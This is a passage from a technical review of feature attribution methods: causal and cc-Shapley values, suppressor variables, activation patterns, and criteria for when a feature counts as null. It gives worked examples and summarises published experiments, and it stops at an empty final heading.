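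The −2.75 for years in the job consists of a direct effect of −1.5 and an indirect effect of −1.25 through income. The −1.75 for income is entirely direct, because income doesn't affect years in the job. In the first row of the table, the ½ for x1 is entirely indirect and the ½ for x2 is entirely direct. Marginal scores don't include indirect effects.

Heskes and colleagues tested this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a model whose inputs are the date, the season and the weather. They compared a day in October with one in December 2012, both at about 13°C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. But 13°C was low for the time of year in October and high in December. The causal scores gave credit to both season and temperature and differed between the two days, while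 the asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version the most natural, but they had no correct answer to compare it with, and they call for user studies.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

A causal method can give x1 half or all of the credit even though f does not depend on x1. As with conditional scores, this is consistent with Shapley's dummy condition, because setting x1 changes v.

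Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, give an example where it seems right to use causal relations among features when assigning importance. One video channel copies another's videos without permission, and a model predicts revenue from the videos. Gao and Zhao argue that all the credit should go to the original creator, even though the copies are identical.

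The question matters most for protected attributes such as sex. Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric weights to a network that predicts income from US census data. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Someone worried that a model reproduces existing inequality through proxies would want a score that reveals this, even if the model uses only the proxies.

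Others reject such a score for the same reason. A developer looking for the input that produced a decision may find that the program never uses the top-ranked feature. The score can also make a permissible selection rule look discriminatory. If gender affects lifting ability, a causal Shapley value for Datta and colleagues' moving company gives gender some of the credit, even though the software selects only on an ability that the job requires. The indirect part of the score doesn't separate gender's effect through permitted routes, such as this ability, from its effect through forbidden ones.

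The asymmetric weights are one way to separate these routes. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions where women applied more often to a competitive department. The college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but gender had no effect within each department. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that weren't in the data, and the rates were 64% and 36%. They put department before gender in every order so that gender's score measured only what gender adds once the department is known. That score was close to zero in the first simulation and clearly above zero in the second.

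A model that had learned the first rule perfectly would ignore gender, so its marginal score would also be zero. The causal test is more useful if the model ignores gender but uses a proxy, such as membership of a men's sports club. However, the user has to decide whether choice of department is a fair route, which no calculation can settle.

### The prediction is not the outcome

Causal Shapley values describe how changes in the world would affect the model's prediction, which may differ from their effect on the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, recall the standard example of ice cream sales, which rise along with drownings but don't cause them. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales alone, causal Shapley values give sales all the credit because changing sales changes the prediction, even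 though banning ice cream wouldn't prevent any drownings.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, therefore replace the model's output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

The resulting scores are called do-Shapley values, and the score for ice cream sales is zero. If Y is the output of a model, do-Shapley values equal causal Shapley values. Jung and colleagues have in mind cases such as a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts and reported bugs affect whether customers stay. No program computes whether a customer stays, so the company can't simply try out different inputs.

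Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. The scores must add up to the effect of setting all the features. A feature gets zero if setting it never changes the outcome, and two features get equal scores if setting either always has the same effect. Finally, the scores of any group of features must add up to roughly the effect of setting that group, with the smallest possible weighted squared error. These axioms refer to interventions, so the theorem also determines the value function, which Shapley's theorem leaves open. But it will persuade only readers who already want to measure the effects of interventions.

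Even when explaining the real outcome, one may not want to credit indirect causes. Jung and colleagues suggest that scores may be easier to interpret if only direct causes get credit, and they show how to remove the other features from the graph first.

### When the graph or the data fall short

All these methods need causal knowledge that users seldom have. Frye and colleagues note that datasets often contain hundreds or thousands of features and that algorithms for finding causal graphs vary greatly in performance. They warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check the assumptions.

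Even if the graph is correct, hidden common causes can prevent an effect from being identifiable, which means that we can calculate it from the graph and the distribution of the observed data. Suppose that X1 causes X2, as in the first row of the table, but a hidden cause of both accounts for half of their association. Setting x1 to 1 then raises the expected value of x2 by only ½, and the causal Shapley values for f = x2 are (¼, ¾) instead of (½, ½). The cases with and without the hidden cause can produce exactly the same data, so collecting more of it wouldn't tell us which one we have, but an experiment that changed x1 would.

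Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its direct effects by a hidden common cause, or by a chain of such links. This condition is quick to check, whereas the time needed to test every set of features separately doubles with each added feature. The condition fails in the example above.

Heskes and colleagues ask the user to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order, instead of providing a full graph. In the bicycle study, the date came first, then season, then weather. For each group, the user also says whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. The method can then calculate every v(S) from ordinary conditional distributions. The user's answers affect the results, as the last two rows of the table show, and the method assumes that no hidden cause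 links features in different groups.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others are held fixed. It then weights the scores by the estimated strength of each causal link. This helps only as far as we can determine the direction of the links from the data. With two correlated, normally distributed features, as in the example, we cannot tell from the data which one is the cause.

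### Questions that experiments leave open

Some measures need even more than a graph and the effects of interventions. Gao and Zhao extend Sobol' indices to features that cause each other. Their measure, counterfactual explainability, describes a model over a whole range of inputs. It treats each feature as the result of its causes plus some randomness of its own, Ei. We redraw Ei, let the change spread to the feature's effects, and record how much the output varies:

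ξ(i) = Var[f(E) − f(E with Ei redrawn)] / (2 · Var[f(E)])

If the features don't affect each other, this measure equals the total Sobol' index. Suppose f = x2 and X2 = X1 + noise, where X1 and the noise have equal variances. Each feature gets ½ if X1 causes X2, but X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 1 if X2 causes X1.

The causal graph can matter even when the features are statistically independent. Let x1 and x2 each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f = x1·x2. If neither feature causes the other, redrawing either one can flip the output, so both get the maximum score of 1. If instead x1 causes x2, with x2 equal to x1 times an independent random sign, the features are still independent, but f equals that sign because x1² = 1. Then x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. Gao and Zhao consider it desirable that people with different beliefs about causes should get different explanations.

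They also show that the measure may not be identifiable even without hidden common causes. Suppose that x2 is equally likely to be 2 or 0 when x1 = 1, and equally likely to be 0 or −2 when x1 = −1. The model is again f = x2, and we know that X1 causes X2. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the score depends on what x2 would be if x1 switched to −1. If x2 would drop to 0, the higher of the two possible values, x1 gets ½. If it would drop to −2, x1 gets 1. Nobody can observe the same case with both values of x1, so even a perfect experiment can't show which is right. Gao and Zhao's remedy is to assume that cases keep their rank in x2 when x1 changes, which gives ½ here. This is true if the noise is simply added to the effect of the causes, but data can't confirm it. Causal Shapley values avoid the problem because they use only averages.

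Counterfactual measures have the advantage that they can take account of the particular case. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) tested this on images of coloured digits where hue was correlated with the digit. One classifier was trained on the colour images and another on greyscale versions, so the second couldn't use hue. Conditional Shapley values were the same for both classifiers. Interventional Shapley values gave hue no credit for the greyscale classifier, as they should, but they did give it credit when the colour classifier recognised a 0. All the 0s were white, so changing their hue would have had no effect.

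The interventional scores were wrong because they average over all images, including those where hue matters. Lee and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values use what is known about each image. The data determined only a range for these values, but for the white zeros that range always included a score of 0. The test is fair because the researchers knew from the design when hue could matter.

### Following the arrows

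When a feature affects the output by several routes, setting the feature changes all of them at once. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes setting the value that passes along a single arrow. It applies the Shapley formula to the arrows, including those from features to the output, instead of to the features, and uses only orderings in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows. In the first row of the table, this gives (1, 0), the same as the asymmetric version.

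The two methods differ if the model also takes the cause as an input. Let f = x1·x2 and X2 = X1 + noise, and compare the input (1, 2) with a baseline where both features and the noise are 0. The asymmetric method sets x1 first, which makes x2 equal to 1 and raises the output to 1. Setting x2 to 2 then adds 1 more, so the scores are (1, 1). With edge interventions, the edge from x1 to the output can also be updated last, when x2 is already 2, and it then adds 2. The scores are (4/3, 2/3) because x1 now gets part of the increase in the product caused by the noise.

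The paper reports much smaller errors for its method than for others. On simulated data with four features, its mean error was 6.84, against 19.80 for marginal scores, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric Shapley values. On the census data, it was 0.12, against 0.21 for the next best, causal Shapley values. But these errors were measured against "correct" scores computed by splitting each cause into separate copies, one per arrow, and adding up the copies' scores. This calculation assumes the same arrow-by-arrow view as the method, so the results don't show that this view is better than the others. The method also needs the full graph.

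In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add causal relations to integrated gradients by fitting a simple model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. A feature's direct score covers only the part of its change that its causes don't explain, and its causes get credit for the rest. In the first row of the table, with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 explains all of x2's change, so the scores are again (1, 0).

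They compared several methods' attributions with the effects of interventions in simulated data. For features without causes of their own, their method ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were close behind but took hours instead of minutes. Both methods had access to the true causal equations, so the test only shows how well they work when those equations are known. When the researchers altered the causal graph in another experiment, missing and reversed arrows made the results worse, but extra arrows did little harm.

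The method's speed makes larger problems feasible, and it handled thousands of genes in real data on cells exposed to interferon, a protein involved in immune defence. It ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did. The other two were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, many of which lie further downstream. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too little credit to intermediate causes and isn't meant for debugging a model.

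### When changing a model's input reveals a real cause

Cheng and colleagues ask when an ordinary model-input intervention is enough to support a claim about the world. They switch a binary feature from 0 to 1, leave the other inputs alone, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that

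- the data include every relevant variable,
- no feature is an effect of the outcome,
- the model gives the true probability of the outcome for every input, and
- the causal graph accounts for every independence in the data, so that no effects cancel by coincidence.

Attributing a prediction to the features a model uses does not require knowing how the features affect each other. If education affects repayment only through income, it adds no information once income is known, so a perfect model does not use it. Indirect causes like this therefore receive zero attribution. A user who wants to credit education for raising income still needs a causal graph.

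In simulations with random graphs, the features with non-zero effects agreed with the true direct causes 93–99% of the time when all variables were observed. Agreement was about 84–99% when some variables were hidden but every hidden direct cause had an observed cause or effect that could stand in for it. When hidden direct causes had no stand-in, agreement fell to 69–86% and the models became less accurate.

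High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model meets the conditions. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car insurance data to predict the cost of damage to the customer's own car. Both models were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six largest effects all came from direct causes, namely the damage to the car and theft. In the random forest, two of the five largest effects came from the severity of the accident, which isn't a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know some of the direct causes can use this difference to choose between equally accurate models.

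## Importance as association with the target: the problem of suppressors

Cheng and colleagues' theorem, which links changes in a model's inputs to real causes, does not apply if some features are effects of the outcome. In medical diagnosis, many features are symptoms, which the disease causes. A good model can then depend heavily on a feature that is unrelated to the disease.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading can be ordinary in an old patient and suspicious in a young one. A good model therefore takes age into account, and most attribution methods give age a nonzero score. A doctor who sees this score could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

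Age is a suppressor here, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors should not count as important, however much the model depends on them.

### The statistical association property

They turn this view into a condition on attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if a non-zero score for a single feature xj (a statistically significant one, if the scores are estimates) always indicates that xj is associated with the target y:

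ej indicates importance ⇒ xj and y are not independent

Here ej is the score of xj. Independence means that knowing xj alone doesn't change the probabilities of y.

The statistical association property allows a feature that is associated with the target to get zero, for example because the model ignores it. Even a method that gives every feature zero has the property, which Haufe and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. Unlike Sensitivity(b), which requires a zero only for features that the function ignores, the property requires a zero for some features that the function uses.

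### Two examples

In Haufe and colleagues' first example, the class Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is Z plus noise. The second is only noise, which is independent of the class but correlated with the noise in the first feature.

Suppose both noises have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Given x2, the expected noise in x1 is 0.8·x2, so the best linear classifier uses the sign of x1 − 0.8·x2. Rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are about (0.78, −0.62). A classifier that uses only x2 is right 50% of the time, one that uses only x1 is right 84% of the time, and the best classifier using both is right 95% of the time.

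The suppressor can have the larger weight. If the noise in x1 had three times the standard deviation of the noise in x2, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to −2.4. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore does not reliably exclude suppressors.

In the second, simpler example, X1 = Y − X2, where X2 is independent of the target Y. The model f = x1 + x2 then recovers Y exactly. When Y = 1 and X2 = 1, X1 is 0 and the output is 1. Changing only the model input x2 to 2 raises the output to 2. But if X2 rises to 2 in the world, X1 falls to −1 and the output stays at 1.

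The statement "the model uses x2" is therefore ambiguous. It is true if it means that the formula contains x2 or that the model would be less accurate without it, but false if it means that the predictions vary with X2 among real cases. The output always equals Y, which is independent of X2.

Attribution methods give different results here too. If Y and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0, the average output is 0, so the attributions have to explain a difference of 1. The marginal Shapley values are (0, 1). Because x1 is at its average, the suppressor gets all the credit. The conditional Shapley values are (½, ½). A method with both completeness and the statistical association property would have to give (1, 0).

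### Which methods credit suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what popular methods give for the first example. The table applies these results to noise terms with variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

| Method | Score of the suppressor x2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62·(x2 − x2′) |
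| Shapley value, marginal | −0.62·x2 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.25·m − 0.31·x2, where m is the noise one would expect in x1 from its value |
| Permutation importance | 0.78 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 0 |

Permutation importance is the increase in squared error when we shuffle a feature's values among the cases. LIME's scores are roughly proportional to the gradient, so they also give importance to the suppressor. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. This change involves x2, so they give importance to the suppressor too.

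FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, quantifies how much the expected output varies with a feature's value. It is zero for x2 because x2 alone doesn't help predict the class or the output. Conditional Shapley values are based on the same expectations but also include what x2 adds when x1 is already known. In that case x2 helps because it shows how much of x1 is noise.

Deletion tests, which reward methods for finding features whose removal lowers accuracy, don't expose the problem. In this example, removing x2 lowers the classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points, so such a test will favour methods that credit suppressors.

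### Ground-truth tests

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested methods on images where they knew which pixels were associated with the class. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right, and all pixels had correlated noise. They therefore counted any importance assigned to the right half as a false positive.

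They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset, and these were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest. They then measured how often a pixel associated with the class outscored one that was not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. FIRM and three methods that use activation patterns came close to 1. Permutation importance and relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right patch, which had no class signal, than to the lower left patch, which had only the class signal and noise.

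These results are strong evidence that popular methods don't reliably locate the class signal. They don't show that the methods misdescribe the classifier, which does use the upper right patch to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The correct answer in the test follows from the disputed definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues also say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

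A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, uses 64 × 64 images of shapes like those in the game Tetris. Some versions have smoothed background noise, so background pixels correlate with pixels in the shape and become suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such benchmarks, reports that this makes explanations worse. But *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) points out that simple edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, beat more advanced methods in these versions. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a method explains a model.

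### Patterns instead of weights

The activation pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, replaces a feature's weight with its covariance with the model's output. Dividing by the variance of the output gives

ai = cov(xi, f(x)) / var(f(x))

which is how much higher the feature is, on average, when the output is one unit higher. In the example with f = x1 + x2, the weights are (1, 1) but the pattern is (1, 0), because the output equals Y and X2 is independent of Y.

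Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. They showed that several explanation methods for networks fail even on linear models, and argued that a method should work in this simplest case before anyone relies on it for networks with millions of parameters. Their first method, PatternNet, estimates a pattern for each neuron from its inputs and output on the training data. It then backpropagates through the network with the patterns in place of the weights, to show the signal in the input that the network detects. Their second method, PatternAttribution, backpropagates with each weight multiplied by its pattern, to estimate how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. For f = x1 + x2 this gives (1·1, 1·0) = (1, 0).

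Both methods were among the best on the 8 × 8 images. But each method's map for a single image closely matched its average map and barely resembled the image, so the maps may reflect the training data more than the prediction. Gjølbye and colleagues add that both methods have shown weaknesses on non-linear problems with suppressors.

Patterns also give a suppressor zero only if the model cancels the noise completely. Suppose training had produced f = x1 + ½·x2. Its output is Y − ½·X2, which falls as X2 rises, so the pattern for x2 is negative. This nonzero value breaks the statistical association property, but it is useful because it shows that this model's predictions vary with the irrelevant feature.

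### Remedies for non-linear models

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends patterns to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. A suppressor can have a steep curve in these models, although people often consider them easy to interpret. The paper's method, PatternGAM, relates each feature to the target separately instead of judging its importance by the curve. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests a different approach, transforming the data to remove correlations between features.

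Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, explains single predictions of any model. It first fits a linear model to f near the input, as LIME does. It then uses training examples close to the input to estimate how each feature varies with the linear model's output, which gives an activation pattern for that neighbourhood. The method uses the model's output instead of the true labels because, they write, using the labels would explain the task and not the model.

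They illustrate this with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a distractor d. The features are

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

and the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best model computes (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Its slopes are s2 for x1, s1 for x2 and s1 − s2 for x3, so the gradient credits the suppressor x3 in almost every case. In PatternLocal, the covariance of x3 with the linear model is proportional to s2 − s1 + (s1 − s2) = 0.

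On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, though, it did no better than edge detectors and sometimes did worse. The edge detectors lost their advantage on brain scans whose artificial lesions have no sharp edges. PatternLocal needs training examples similar to the input, and the same part of the image should represent the same thing across examples. This is reasonable for standardized medical scans but often not for ordinary photographs.

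### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the problem to a causal structure. A collider is a variable with two causes, and observing it makes its causes informative about each other. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which has a probability of 15%. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87% for C = 40 but only 21% for C = 60, because the larger breakfast explains more of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values, calculated from such conditional probabilities, therefore give large breakfasts a negative score, as if they protected against diabetes.

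Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature in question but set the others by intervention. The contribution of feature Xj to a set S is

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and its cc-Shapley value (short for "causal context") is the usual Shapley average of these contributions. If we set a patient's glucose by hand, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets zero. Glucose still gets credit, including for the extra precision that comes from knowing C.

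The do-Shapley values from the previous section also give breakfast a score of zero, but they give glucose zero too, because changing a patient's glucose doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, still give breakfast a negative score.

In one experiment, Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and measured how accounting for a second feature changed the apparent effect of the first. They used an algorithm to infer the causal graphs from the data, which is possible in linear systems if the noise isn't normally distributed. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the effect considerably, but setting it left the effect almost unchanged.

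In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative because blood sugar measurements acted as colliders. Its cc-Shapley values were correctly positive. A third experiment used real measurements of proteins in cells. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its cc-Shapley values also showed this association, but its ordinary values were mixed or negative. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data.

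The method requires the causal graph and assumes there are no hidden common causes. It must also train two models for every feature and every set of other features, and its scores don't generally satisfy completeness. Because it describes the relation between the features and the real outcome, it can't show whether a particular model has learned that relation.

### The case for crediting suppressors

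A suppressor is a cause of the model's output, which matters to someone who wants to debug or attack the model. An attacker who controls only x2 can make f = x1 + x2 produce any output. If the sensor for x2 breaks and always reports 0, the output becomes Y − X2 instead of Y. If the model is moved to a hospital where X2 no longer affects X1, the output becomes Y + X2. Someone who relied on a score of zero for x2 would miss these risks.

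Wilming and colleagues accept in their benchmark paper that a feature's influence on the output can matter for debugging. Like supporters of conditioning, they object that changing correlated features one at a time reveals little about how a model behaves in normal use. However, broken sensors and attackers do change one input at a time.

Suppressors can also be important in a purely statistical sense. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes a feature's marginal association with the target from its conditional association, which captures what the feature adds to prediction when the other features are already available. A suppressor has a conditional association with the target but no marginal one.

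An auditor may need to know both whether a model uses a feature and whether the feature is associated with the model's output. Suppose that x2 is a protected attribute, such as sex, and that a hiring model uses it only to remove irrelevant differences from a test score. The model's output can then be independent of sex. A high importance score for sex would be a false alarm if the law forbids unequal predictions, but an importance score of zero would hide a violation if the law forbids any use of the attribute.

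### Is the property necessary?

Haufe and colleagues claim that their property is necessary for all three purposes of attribution that they list: diagnosing and correcting models and data, scientific discovery, and finding targets for intervention.

For diagnosis, whether the property helps depends on the fault. A watermark in an image might be a shortcut that reveals the class, or a nuisance that the model has to filter out. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that current attributions can't distinguish these cases, and a method with the property would at least give the nuisance an attribution of zero. But Haufe and colleagues also mention developers who want to remove inputs that a model doesn't use. In the first example, a developer who took a zero attribution to mean that the model doesn't use x2 would remove it and cut accuracy from 95% to 84%.

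For scientific discovery, the property prevents false leads but can also hide real ones. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on a complex interaction between genes. If the disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants (an exclusive-or), and each variant is independently present in half the population, neither variant alone is associated with the disease. Any method with the property must assign both variants zero importance and so miss the discovery.

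Wilming and colleagues consider such exact cancellation irrelevant in practice. A slight imbalance in one variant would give the other a slight association with the disease, but that association could be too weak to detect. The newer remedies also credit features that the property excludes. In the PatternLocal paper's example, x1 and x2 are each independent of the class, yet both rightly get credit. Martin and Haufe themselves argue that single-feature association is not enough, and their proof that cc-Shapley has the property assumes that no such cancellation occurs.

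Association with the target is the wrong test for choosing interventions. Changing either gene variant would always change whether the disease occurs, although neither is associated with it. Treating an associated symptom may not cure the disease. Someone who only wants to change the model's output can do so by changing a suppressor.

The property is therefore necessary for a narrower claim, that a highlighted feature is informative about the target by itself. Weakening it to conditional association would allow interacting features to be highlighted, but also suppressors, and data alone can't always distinguish the two. Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, X1 and X2. The data would have the same distribution if Y and X2 were the coin flips and X1 were a measurement of Y that is reversed whenever X2 is 1. When Y = 1, the cc-Shapley values of X1 and X2 are (¼, ¼) if the features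 cause Y, and (¼, 0) if X2 only affects the measurement.

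## What counts as a feature that contributes nothing

The disagreement about suppressors is partly about which features should score zero. A patient's age should score zero if the criterion is association with the disease, but not if the criterion is whether the model uses it. A null feature is one that is irrelevant under a stated criterion. *Null importance*, by Garvesh Raskutti, Kris Sankaran and Jiaxin Ye, defines the main criteria, gives conditions under which they agree, and examines what a score of zero can prove.

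### Features that the function ignores

The weakest criterion is that the model's output has zero slope with respect to the feature at the given input. The function f(x) = x² meets this criterion at x = 0, even though moving x away from 0 in either direction changes the output.

A stricter criterion is that the output depends only on the other features in some neighbourhood of the input, however small. The function x² fails this test at 0, but a saturated function passes it wherever the output has levelled off.

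The other features can also vary within the region, which matters when features interact. In the loan example, f = 3·x1 + x1·x2, an applicant with no income scores 0 regardless of years in the job, so the slope for years is zero. But every neighbourhood of this applicant includes people with a tiny income, whose scores depend on their years in the job. Years in the job is therefore not null in any neighbourhood of this applicant.

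Under the strictest criterion, a feature contributes nothing if changing it alone never changes the model's output. The Dummy axiom, as Sundararajan and Najmi state it, requires a score of zero for such a feature. Sarpong and Commey note that Sensitivity(b) is the same requirement for differentiable models. One pair of inputs can prove that a feature has an effect, but no number of tests can prove that a continuous feature has none. The model's formula sometimes can, as when a linear model gives the feature a weight of zero.

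### Features that add nothing to any set

Shapley's dummy condition concerns the value function v. Feature i is a null player if

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S)

for every set S of the other features. If f ignores a feature, that feature is a null player when v fills the gaps from a baseline or from the marginal distribution. It may not be one when v conditions on the data, as the copied feature showed.

A null player can also be a feature that f uses. Suppose that

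f = x1 + x1·x2·(1 − x2)

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Since x2·(1 − x2) is zero at both 0 and 1, switching x2 from its baseline to its actual value never changes the output. Baseline Shapley therefore gives (1, 0). But x2 does affect the output at values in between, and integrated gradients passes through those values, so it gives (7/6, −1/6). For integrated gradients to guarantee a score of zero, the feature must have no effect along the whole path.

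### Features that don't help to predict or change the outcome

The remaining criteria concern the real outcome Y, such as whether a borrower repays.

Predictive risk is the average loss of the best model in some class, such as all linear models. A feature is null under this criterion if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. Whether a feature is null therefore depends on the model class and the loss function.

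A feature is conditionally independent of Y if, once we know all the other features, knowing this feature too doesn't change the probabilities of Y. This criterion doesn't involve a model. The statistical association property uses a different kind of independence, which considers the feature by itself.

A feature is causally null if the distribution of Y is the same whatever value we set the feature to:

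P(Y | do(Xi = a)) = P(Y | do(Xi = b)) for all values a and b.

These criteria can easily disagree. Education that affects repayment only through income is conditionally independent of repayment given income, but it isn't causally null.

A feature that is conditionally independent of the target can still reduce predictive risk when the class of models is too simple. Let X1 be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let Y = X2 = X1². X1 determines Y, so X2 is conditionally independent of Y given X1. But if only linear models are allowed, the best model with X2 makes no errors, while the best one without it always predicts the average of Y, 1/3, and has a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09. X2 therefore isn't null under predictive risk.

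Redundancy causes another kind of disagreement. If X2 is an exact copy of X1 and Y = ½·X1 + ½·X2, each feature is conditionally independent of Y given the other, even though the formula uses both. Deleting every conditionally null feature would therefore remove both X1 and X2, leaving no features to predict Y from.

### When the criteria agree

*Null importance* proves several results about agreement:

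- No effect on the function is equivalent to conditional independence if Y = f(X) exactly, f is smooth enough, and the feature still varies over a continuous range when we know the others. The equivalence covers only inputs that occur in the data.
- No change in predictive risk is equivalent to conditional independence if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true probabilities of Y, with or without the feature, and only those probabilities minimise the loss. Squared error doesn't qualify, because a model can minimise it by getting the average right.
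- No association is equivalent to no causal effect if someone assigned the feature's values at random.
- If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional independence from Y implies independence from Y. The reverse can fail when features interact.

An experiment can satisfy the random-assignment condition, but the others are harder to meet because most real outcomes are noisy and most datasets contain correlated features. An analyst who has shown that a feature is null under one criterion therefore usually needs a separate argument to show that it is null under another.

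The paper points out that definitions of fairness differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar predictions, which is close to requiring no effect in a neighbourhood. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the predictions unchanged. A model can meet one of these standards and violate another, so nobody can check the claim that "sex plays no part" without knowing which standard is meant.

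### What a score of zero proves

Most attribution methods guarantee that a null feature gets zero, but not the converse. For Shapley values, this guarantee follows from the definition of a null player. Such a feature adds nothing to any set, so the average of what it adds is zero.

The guarantee needs the condition for every set. *Null importance* states a causal version for any feature whose value, when set by itself, makes no difference to the expected output, but this isn't enough. For example, let f be the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, so that f is 1 only if they differ. At (1, 0), the values are:

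| Features set | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | ½ |
| x1 | ½ |
| x2 | ½ |
| Both | 1 |

Setting either feature alone changes nothing, but each adds ½ when the other is already set, so each has a Shapley value of ¼. The paper's proof actually uses the stronger condition that the feature adds nothing to any set, under which the result is correct.

The reverse inference, from a score of zero to a null feature, is invalid. Suppose that a drug improves the health of most patients by one point but lowers it by one point in patients with an allergy:

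f = x1·(1 − 2·x2)

where x1 is 1 if the patient takes the drug and x2 is 1 if the patient has the allergy. For an allergic patient who takes it, the output is −1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the drug adds 1 if we switch it on first and subtracts 1 if we switch it on after the allergy, so its Shapley value is 0. On the straight line used by integrated gradients, the slope for the drug is 1 − 2t, which also averages 0. Both methods give (0, −1).

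The drug matters for this patient, because stopping it would move the output from −1 to 0. The gradient for the drug at the input is −1, so it reflects this effect. Sensitivity(a) doesn't rule out the drug's attribution of zero, because it applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature. If the baseline is instead the same allergic patient without the drug, (0, 1), the drug's attribution is −1.

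Exact cancellation may be rare, and *Null importance* cites no evidence that it is common for causal Shapley values. But near-cancellation is just as misleading. If x2 measures severity and we set it to 0.9, both methods give the drug a score of 0.1. This looks like a small benefit, but stopping the drug would raise the output from −0.8 to 0.

The null axiom requires a score of zero for features that contribute nothing, but it does not require a nonzero score for features that do contribute. Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, describes a network that can recognise a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers, and writes that the null axiom forbids a score of zero for either one. In this example, each feature has a positive Shapley value because of efficiency and symmetry, not the null axiom.

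Some measures are zero exactly when a feature contributes nothing in a particular sense. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is zero exactly when the two are independent. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which compares the best models with and without a feature, is zero exactly when the feature is null under predictive risk. Correlation is zero when two variables are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent. If X is normally distributed with mean 0, its correlation with X² is zero, even though X determines X².

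### Patches made to be null

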